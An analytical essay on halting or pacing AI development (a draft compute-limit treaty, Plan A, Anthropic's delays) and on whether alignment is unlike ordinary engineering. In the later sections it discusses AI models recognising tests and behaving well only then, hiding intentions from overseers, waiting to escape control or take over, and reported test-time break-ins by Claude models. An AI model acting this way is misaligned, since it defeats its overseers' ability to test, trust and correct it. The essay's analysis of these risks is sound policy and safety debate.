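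Eliminating carbon emissions from long-distance flights still requires abstention. Ending the nuclear danger through disarmament does too, because a state that dismantles its warheads gets nothing in return that does the same job. The argument therefore weakens the broad contrast between AI and all other dangers more than it weakens Hinton's remark about carbon.

### A draft treaty

In November 2025, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published a detailed draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold back superintelligence until people can build it safely, which the team thinks might take decades.

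The main limit is on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition has to approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is lower than the training compute companies were already using. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models but could not train another one that size. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and they chose a low limit because one set too high could be disastrous.

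The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 running continuously would take two years to reach the upper limit. They would reach the lower limit in about a week, so someone with a legal set of chips could still carry out small runs without approval.

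Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by following supply chains, checking for unusual electricity use, inspecting sites at short notice and listening to whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the data centres. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the draft allows the coalition to disrupt a dangerous project if pressure fails.

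Limits on computing would not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, then after four years a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes about 80 times as much computing today. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make compliance harder to verify. Governments have restricted research before, mostly on weapons, but this ban would cover work that thousands of people now do openly for a living.

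Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they say the political will doesn't exist. If they are right, AI passes the full-compliance test, because a willing government could start carrying out the treaty's terms.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a partial form of abstention. In it, the American and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030.

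*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Kokotajlo's interview about the plan, lists four principles. Governments would forbid the rapid acceleration that comes from letting AI automate AI research. Companies would publish what they do in their research data centres, though customers' conversations would stay private. Companies in several countries would be free to catch up with the leaders. If the deal broke down, each side could make sure the data centres built under it were destroyed.

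That last rule exists because computing power would keep growing during the deal. Kokotajlo expects that if a race resumed, the racers might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when they stopped, and everything would happen faster. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country can disable the other's new data centres without attacking its territory.

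Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the two countries would come to trust the arrangement. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so auditors could track each new chip to a licensed data centre. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could also find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to become decisive. The equipment for monitoring what the chips are doing would take another year or two to develop.

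Under Plan A, the companies stop in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies monitor them, and use them to work on alignment. Plan A is only partly abstention, because people refrain from racing for about a decade but still need a technical solution at the end.

The AI 2040 team considered a full halt, which they call Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes their view that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. They would prefer a halt if they thought the deal would last and that building more capable AI early on was too risky. But Plan A, the agreement they favour instead, may be nearly as fragile. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the team's own analysis put the chance of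 the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent.

The authors also doubt that governments will try it. Friedman gives their estimates as 3 to 15 per cent, and the summary of the interview gives 5 to 20. Friedman's main complaint is that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. This is a fair objection to Plan A as a forecast of what is achievable, but it doesn't separate AI from climate change, because someone who says that climate change lacks only political will makes the same assumption about coal.

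### Does a halt only postpone the danger?

In a 2022 essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky himself gave the best-known argument against relying on abstention. He wrote that people can't simply decide not to build very capable AI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He predicted that two years after the first company or country becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. In his view, if all the leaders hold back, they gain time, but weaker companies and countries eventually catch up.

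The one exception he allowed was a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. In a March 2023 article for *Time* magazine, he asked for something close to this, an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on computing power that governments would lower over the years as algorithms improved. He had declined to sign that month's open letter for a six-month pause because he thought its proposal didn't go far enough. His position had changed less than it might seem, since he still thought a halt by the leading companies alone would fail and now wanted governments to impose the wider halt.

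Any abstention has to last as long as the danger does. A country that closes its coal plants has to keep them closed, and a disarmed state must not rearm. Keeping coal plants closed gets easier with time, because solar panels and batteries keep getting cheaper and eventually few people want the coal. But the temptation to build advanced AI grows with time, because better chips make a secret project cheaper and the reward for cheating gets larger. Astral Codex Ten points out that training which takes a city-sized data centre today might one day need only a university department's equipment, and that preventing this might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

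Treaties also end. Astral Codex Ten cites the limits on American and Russian long-range weapons, which lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. If a treaty banning superintelligence ended, anyone who then built it would still face whatever part of the alignment problem researchers had not yet solved.

A permanent halt on building superintelligence would remove the need to know how to align one, just as a country that never builds nuclear power stations doesn't need to know how to store their waste. But Scher and colleagues propose a halt that lasts only until researchers have solved the critical problems. They therefore treat alignment as unsolved, and their treaty would give researchers time to work on it. The halt would count as a solution to the danger while it lasted, but people who contrast AI with other catastrophic risks can reasonably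 say that they were asking for more than that.

### What people would give up

Giving up coal is bearable because other energy sources can replace it, but nothing else promises the benefits that superintelligence does. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he knows the harm a delay can do. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty would forgo some of these benefits, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead in AI. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian government, they concede, though they think fewer than the present course does.

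Giving up advanced AI would be a smaller loss than it sounds, because existing models would remain in use. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved again, people would spend 20 years working out what to do with it, with effects as large as those of the internet. The gains would be much greater in the Plan A scenario, where the economy roughly doubles every year.

Most of what people would give up by not building advanced AI depends on alignment. A superintelligence that nobody controls might cure diseases, but nobody could count on it. Until alignment is solved, abstaining means giving up a gamble on those cures, and a halt that ended with a solution would only delay them. A great many people could still die during the delay. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is very small should therefore oppose a halt. Amodei's position is close to this, although he thinks the risks will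 be very small only if people make the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts this more than he argues for it.

Because advanced AI has no substitute, a government gives up more by not building it than by closing a coal plant, but how much a government will give up to avoid a danger is a question of political will.

### One country that refuses

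Hinton's doubts about a pause in 2023 were also about whether countries would be willing to stop. According to Daniel, Hinton told CNN that if the United States stopped developing AI, "China wouldn't".

Companies are in a similar position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the leaders of American AI were coming to agree that they might soon have to slow down, but that none could realistically do it alone. Steelmakers that want to switch to hydrogen have the same problem.

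Not building advanced AI works only if almost every country takes part, whereas cutting carbon emissions does some good even if only one country does it. If countries responsible for 90 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions stopped emitting, they would prevent about 90 per cent of the further warming from carbon dioxide. If countries with 90 per cent of the world's AI chips stopped and the rest built a misaligned superintelligence, everyone might die anyway. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone, before a Chinese company caught up. A deal with China that nobody enforced in other countries would probably gain a couple of years.

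This makes the political task harder, but it is still easier than Hinton suggested. Astral Codex Ten notes that China is behind, so it would be better off with a deal that froze the race than if it lost. Kokotajlo also points out that a country's own AI might turn on it, which its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do. If leaders come to believe that, each has a selfish reason to stop building it.

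### Two bans that people have tried

Governments have abstained from dangerous technologies before, with mixed results. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile germ weapons. Nearly every country has joined. But the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped write it, secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow didn't admit the leak until 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft agreement.

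The ban on human cloning has done better. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and dozens of countries then outlawed human cloning. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported that they had cloned monkeys, which suggests that cloning a person may be close to feasible. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

Few people wanted a cloned child, however, and no country feared that a rival would gain power by making one. The scientists who gave up work on mirror life also saw little to gain from it. Even when the gains are small, one person can defy a consensus. Also in 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although most of his profession thought nobody should do this yet. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the births.

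Superintelligence is more like germ weapons than cloning, because a government that cheated on a ban could expect to gain a great deal. But cheating would currently be easier to detect with AI. A germ-weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory, while about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, according to the estimate in the summary of Kokotajlo's interview. The Soviet experience is a good argument for the inspectors that Scher and colleagues insist on, but a weaker argument against a ban, since a world in which every major power openly built germ weapons would probably have been worse.

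### How far pacing has gone in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing AI development, because the world lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. A day after publication, there were more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

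The letter is evidence against the claim that a halt needs only political will. Its signatories would have to carry out the halt, and they say that some of the tools don't exist. But the missing tools are ways of tracking chips and checking what they do. Engineers can describe these tools and estimate how long they will take to build, which nobody can do for alignment.

Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government control over the pace of development. For the speed limit, he suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. He still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". By "infeasible" he means, as Hinton does, that people lack the will to stop. He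 considers it undesirable because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, wants the benefits, and believes that people can build it safely.

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for this kind of research.

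In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) put these measures into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. The effect was small because the company's research continued while the big training run was on hold. Waiting periods had a larger effect in the model because they slow the research itself.

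| Waiting period, if companies kept to it throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because Amodei is describing what Anthropic loses from the delay and Lifland is describing what everyone else gains.

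Lifland welcomes the proposals but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States can't slow down for that long alone because its lead over China is far too short. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei's essay says little about international agreement, though it praises the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help the two governments warn each other after an incident, but it wouldn't limit what either country trains.

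## Whether alignment is a different kind of technical problem

A slowdown would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but people disagree about how much that would help. If alignment is an ordinary engineering problem, researchers can try their methods on each new model, fix whatever goes wrong and expect to succeed eventually, as aircraft makers did. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this approach to work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare alignment with three fields in which even careful engineers have had costly or deadly failures.

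### Space probes, reactors and hackers

Engineers can't repair most space probes after launch, and they can't fully reproduce the conditions of a flight beforehand. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of NASA's Mars Observer, which cost $813 million. It flew for 330 days and lost contact three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. A vacuum chamber on Earth would not have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity.

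His other example is Viking 1, a lander that could receive new software by radio in case something unexpected went wrong. In 1982, after six years on Mars, it received an update meant to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so NASA could not send another one to fix it. Engineers who plan to correct a superintelligence would have a similar problem if its willingness to accept corrections was the first thing to fail. But Viking 1 is a weaker example than Mars Observer because, as a commenter suggested, NASA might have caught the error by testing the update on a copy of the lander.

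Nuclear reactors are difficult for other reasons. *IABIED Book Review*, a summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and its critics, lists four from the book: the reaction is too fast for people, the margin for error is narrow, the reaction amplifies itself, and the machinery is complicated. In a reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. If each generation of neutrons is 1 per cent larger than the last, the power grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations, which take about a second or less. Operators can control a reactor only because roughly 0.65 per cent of the neutrons are released late, many of them by several seconds. While the reaction depends on those late neutrons, its power changes slowly enough for people to respond. A difference of less than 1 per cent in the number of neutrons per generation therefore separates a steady reactor from a runaway one, and Yudkowsky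 and Soares fear a similarly narrow margin between a useful AI and one that rapidly improves itself.

Soviet engineers may have known how the Chernobyl reactor could explode before it did in 1986. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had calculated, in secret reports, how that type of reactor could explode in the same circumstances. The authorities thought the fix too expensive and told operators to keep the reactor out of that state, but the control room didn't display the figure they needed to do so. If this is right, Soviet engineers had a theory good enough to predict the disaster, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory for a superintelligence.

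Computer security adds an intelligent opponent who looks for flaws. *AI safety mindset* quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who says that engineers think about how to make things work, while security experts think about how "things can be made to fail". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that superintelligence complicates this further because the opponent could be the system the engineers are building.

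Kraus also warns that such comparisons can mislead. Nuclear weapons, for instance, developed from explosives that were already lethal, while AI has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. A comparison can show that a difficulty is real in another field, but showing that alignment shares it takes separate evidence.

### One chance to get it right

The best-known argument is that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI is able to kill everyone. Being able to retry makes success much more likely. If each attempt at a project has a 10 per cent chance of success, someone who can survive failure and try 22 times has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, even without learning anything from the failures.

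Having only one chance to get alignment right makes failure worse, but not more likely. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points out that by definition nobody can learn from failure with any existential risk. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water can't learn from the mistake if the water contains a deadly poison, but few people worry about this because bottled water almost never does. Any argument that alignment is likely to fail therefore has to rest on the problem's other features.

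There may also be many critical tries, since each more powerful model could be dangerous in a new way. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that the risk then has to fall quickly from one model to the next. Suppose the first dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, the second 5 per cent, the third 3.3 per cent and so on, with each chance independent of the others. The chance of surviving 1,000 models is then about 47 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero as more are built. If the risk instead falls with the square of the model's place in the sequence (10 per cent, 2.5, 1.1 and so on), the chance of survival never drops below about 84 per cent.

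### From safe tests to dangerous conditions

Developers can safely experiment only on models whose failures they would survive. Good behaviour then has to carry over to models that could do irreversible harm. In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky treats this step as a large part of the danger.

*IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment that shows how such a step can fail. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a computer game, where the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got it. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward in training, so the researchers could not tell from good results which goal the AI had learned. Researchers can fix this by putting the coin in random places during training, but only if they realise beforehand that the coin's position matters.

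Nobody can safely train a superintelligence under the condition that matters, which is a real chance to take over. The book's online supplement, quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares training without that chance to making your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would make a good dictator of the country. Bob might behave well only because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job.

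### Models that notice the test

Current AI models can sometimes detect when developers are testing them. If a model has goals that its developers would remove, it has a reason to behave well only during tests.

Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently during tests, because engineers had programmed them to. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million cars had software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. AI developers also monitor models in ordinary use, but with a superintelligence, ordinary use would already be the critical try.

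Training a model not to show bad intentions may only teach it to hide them. This appears to have happened when Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning.

### Grown systems and missing yardsticks

Soares describes AI systems as grown rather than crafted. He told Clearer Thinking that when ChatGPT flattered its users too much, OpenAI couldn't directly adjust the model's internals to reduce the flattery. The company added an instruction to stop, which largely didn't work.

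People have used many things they didn't understand. Yudkowsky himself mentions metallurgists, who for a long time worked from recipes and couldn't predict the crystal structure of their alloys. They could still bend a bar to see whether it broke, and being tested didn't change how the bar behaved. Poor understanding is much more dangerous when tests are also unreliable, because engineers usually rely on one to compensate for lacking the other.

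Alignment also has no agreed measure of success. When an AI has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail and training corrects it, or as the MIRI essay puts it, "reality hits back". Nothing comparable corrects a bad goal that produces good behaviour in every training example. Human ratings are an imperfect substitute, because an AI can earn a high rating by fooling the rater. The book's online chapter *A Cursed Problem* sets the modest target of getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe, but even for that target there is no way to tell in advance whether somebody has met it.

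Finally, the systems become more capable while researchers are working on them. The MIRI essay warns that a sharp gain in ability could break several safeguards at once. It compares this with human evolution, which selected people for having surviving children. That worked fairly well for tens of thousands of years, but then people invented contraception and many other technologies in a very short time.

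Critics dispute the comparison with evolution. *IABIED Book Review* reports their argument that natural selection can change only genes, which influence a brain indirectly, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think a child learning values is a closer comparison. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, try clever tests and make changes. These are good reasons to expect training to shape goals more precisely than evolution did. But developers may still be unable to check what goals a model ended up with, just as parents can't check what values a child has learned.

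### The same features in the other dangers

The table shows which of the six features apply to each of the five cases already examined. If Yudkowsky is right, all six apply without qualification to aligning a superintelligence.

| Feature | Missile defence | Deterrence | Engineered pathogens | Carbon removal | Asteroid deflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad enough failure allows no second try | Yes, in a large attack | Yes | Only for the worst pathogens | No | Only for the largest asteroids |
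| Safe tests differ greatly from the real danger | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Slightly, since asteroids vary |
| The thing under test can recognise the test | No, but an enemy can hold back its best decoys | Partly, since governments can hide their intentions | No | No | No |
| People understand its inner workings poorly | No | Partly, since leaders are hard to predict | Partly | No | Partly, until a probe measures it |
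| No agreed measure shows success | No | Yes | Partly | Rarely | No |
| The threat improves during the work | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though the task grows | No |

None of the features is unique to AI. The ability to recognise a test comes closest, since pathogens, carbon dioxide, asteroids and warheads can't do it. Missile defence has some of the same difficulties as alignment, because the opponent adapts and nobody can stage a realistic attack. But engineers can tell whether an interceptor hit its target, and they understand the physics of why it missed if it did.

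Deterrence shares all six features at least in part. Nobody can rehearse a nuclear war, and eighty years without one could be due to good policy or luck. A government that plans to cheat on a treaty can behave well while inspectors are in the country. The resemblance isn't surprising, because deterrence and alignment both involve predicting what a mind will do when it gets the chance to cause great harm.

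The combination of features is therefore not quite unique to AI either, though AI has them to a greater degree than rival leaders do. Rival leaders have roughly human abilities, most of them fear death, and people have long experience of dealing with them.

The best candidate for a difference in kind is that an AI system may become the opponent of the engineers who built it. An interceptor can miss and a respirator can leak, but neither can do so deliberately, or work properly until a serious emergency and then choose to fail. Engineers working on the other risks build tools to use against a separate threat, while alignment researchers have to make the possible threat itself trustworthy.

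This is new in engineering but familiar in politics. A government that gives a general an army has to consider whether the general will use it to seize power, and it can't find out by testing the general with ten soldiers first. Governments handle this partly by choosing generals carefully and dividing power so that no general is stronger than everyone else combined. Carlsmith wants to do the same with AI, so that no single system could ever take over if the rest of the world opposed it. He thinks this is plausible, but that keeping many powerful AIs from coordinating would be harder, especially since people would probably need some of them to guard against the others.

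### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematics has almost none of these features, and AI has done very well at it. In 2026 AI systems solved some of its most famous open problems, and in November the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. Kraus notes that Sable, the fictional AI that destroys humanity in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, can also solve the Riemann hypothesis. Real AI reached that point about 14 months after the book came out, without acquiring the power to take over.

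One reason for this success is that mathematicians can check answers by computer. Someone writes a proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies that each step follows from the rules. It doesn't matter whether the author was a person or an AI, or was honest. A mistaken proof wastes some computing time and harms nobody, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that pass. A proof that passes doesn't have to face a more dangerous test later.

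People still have to check that the statement the computer verified is the one they meant. This is usually easy for a famous conjecture, because mathematicians agreed on the wording long ago, but it is most of the problem for alignment, because nobody has a formal statement of what it means for an AI to reliably do what people intend. A proof about a neural network would also depend on a mathematical description of the world the network acts in, and any such description leaves things out. Yudkowsky says in his 2026 essay that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle, and that his institute never thought otherwise.

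The mathematical results are therefore good evidence that AI can find ideas that people missed, but weaker evidence that it can solve alignment. AI could help most with the parts that people can state exactly, such as proving that the software isolating a model is free of a particular kind of flaw. But people would have to judge for themselves whether a proposed method would align a superintelligence. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think people can't tell which proposals are right. He calls this a rather bold claim, and it probably goes too far, since researchers already reject many proposals by finding cases in which they fail. It is much harder to know that a proposal has no such cases.

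### How much can researchers learn from weaker models?

Many alignment researchers accept that there will be critical tries but expect to be well prepared for them. Carlsmith points out that people have got difficult things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising in safer situations similar enough to the real one.

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in a reply to Yudkowsky's essay that every level of AI ability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker models can substantially reduce it. Researchers can test alignment methods on those models, use them for further research and strengthen the world's defences. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker models, how well they use the time and how closely those models resemble the later ones.

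Yudkowsky answers that he never denied that people can learn from weaker models, but he questions whether they can learn enough. He compares their position to France's before the Second World War. French generals had learned a great deal from the First World War and built the Maginot Line to apply those lessons. They expected a German attack through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days and probably a week, which would give them time to move troops, but the Germans came through too quickly. The French had many chances to fight German soldiers, but they lost their country when they lost the campaign.

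The example is less one-sided than he intends. A commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. Another asked whether an AI that tried to take over would also be doing something difficult for the first time. If so, its first attempt might well fail and give people a warning. An AI could avoid this by waiting until it was nearly certain to win, but some AIs might not be able to wait, because their developers could replace them with models that have different goals.

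In *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that AIs would wait so successfully. He expects a long series of models with gradually increasing abilities and responsibilities, and he expects any tendency to pursue hidden goals to show up in increasingly large failures. For people to notice nothing, every model would have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Each would also have to care enough about whether its successors succeed to leave the takeover to them.

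Critics reply that a misaligned model that can't yet take over has no reason to show it is misaligned, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a more capable model would behave. Shlegeris answers that a difference in conditions doesn't always matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

Neither analogy shows how similar weak and strong models will be in the ways that matter. As Marks says, the disagreement is quantitative, and the essay doesn't provide the quantities. Barak has a good case that models won't hide misalignment perfectly for a long time, because today's models misbehave in ways that people notice. But he concedes that people might explain away the failures and still end up in a very bad position.

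Some researchers hope to manage without a full solution. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes concentrating on catching and fixing misaligned models, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The proposal is meant for early systems with broadly human abilities, because people would have a chance to notice a bad model and replace it.

### Does gradual progress make alignment ordinary?

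Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish AIs weak enough to study safely from AIs powerful enough to kill everyone. Kraus says they don't explain why the division should be so sharp. If abilities increase in small steps, a method that works on one model should usually work on the next, and researchers could repair it when it started to weaken.

The AI Futures Project also expects progress without sudden jumps but doesn't find this reassuring. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but so steep that few people would want to ski down it. Small steps help only if researchers have time to study each one before the next. Waiting periods like the ones Amodei proposes would give them that time, making alignment somewhat more like ordinary engineering.

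In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the idea of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI does good or harm when people put it to use, which gives governments and companies many opportunities to step in. They think most limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. They write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and they don't think it requires a scientific breakthrough.

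AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that hospitals are cautious and rarely use complex AI for predictions about patients. But in one study 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

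The break-ins by Claude models partly support both sides. They happened during tests, so a model can do harm before anyone deploys it, but ordinary isolation would have prevented them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Their argument is persuasive for systems that people can isolate and monitor, and it fits well with Shlegeris's list of known measures. It doesn't show that aligning a superintelligence would be easy, because they think superintelligence is either impossible or incoherent, depending on the definition. Their argument therefore gives little reassurance to people who expect superintelligence.

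### What evidence would favour each side

Some critics complain that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. *IABIED Book Review* quotes an essay that likens their method to theology because it relies on long chains of reasoning about beings that don't exist. The complaint is partly justified, since they discount good behaviour by weak models on the grounds that their theory and the opposing one both predict it.

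One pessimist in the discussion of Barak's post said their expectations would change if models almost never failed safety tests, lied in their written reasoning or deleted a user's code. A full explanation of how GPT-2 Small works would also help, though OpenAI released that model in 2019 and it is tiny by today's standards. Another commenter warned that developers might eliminate the test failures without fixing their cause and mistake that for progress.

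Predictions made in advance would be better evidence. If researchers used a theory to forecast how each new model would misbehave in unfamiliar situations, and were right for several generations in a row, alignment would begin to resemble fusion research, where people can at least calculate how much progress remains. Evidence that methods developed on weak models kept working on much stronger ones, including in tests the models could not recognise as tests, would help even more.

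The pessimists' case would be stronger if an alignment method worked for several generations of models and then suddenly failed, especially if researchers could trace the failure to the model discovering a realistic way to escape control. It would also be stronger if researchers looked inside a well-behaved model and found that it had been waiting for such a chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made predictions that people can check sooner. They expect AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If it did both, they would have to reconsider how much the outside world limits AI. If it did neither but kept improving at mathematics and programming, a takeover would look harder than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, and developers would probably have more chances to learn from their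 mistakes.
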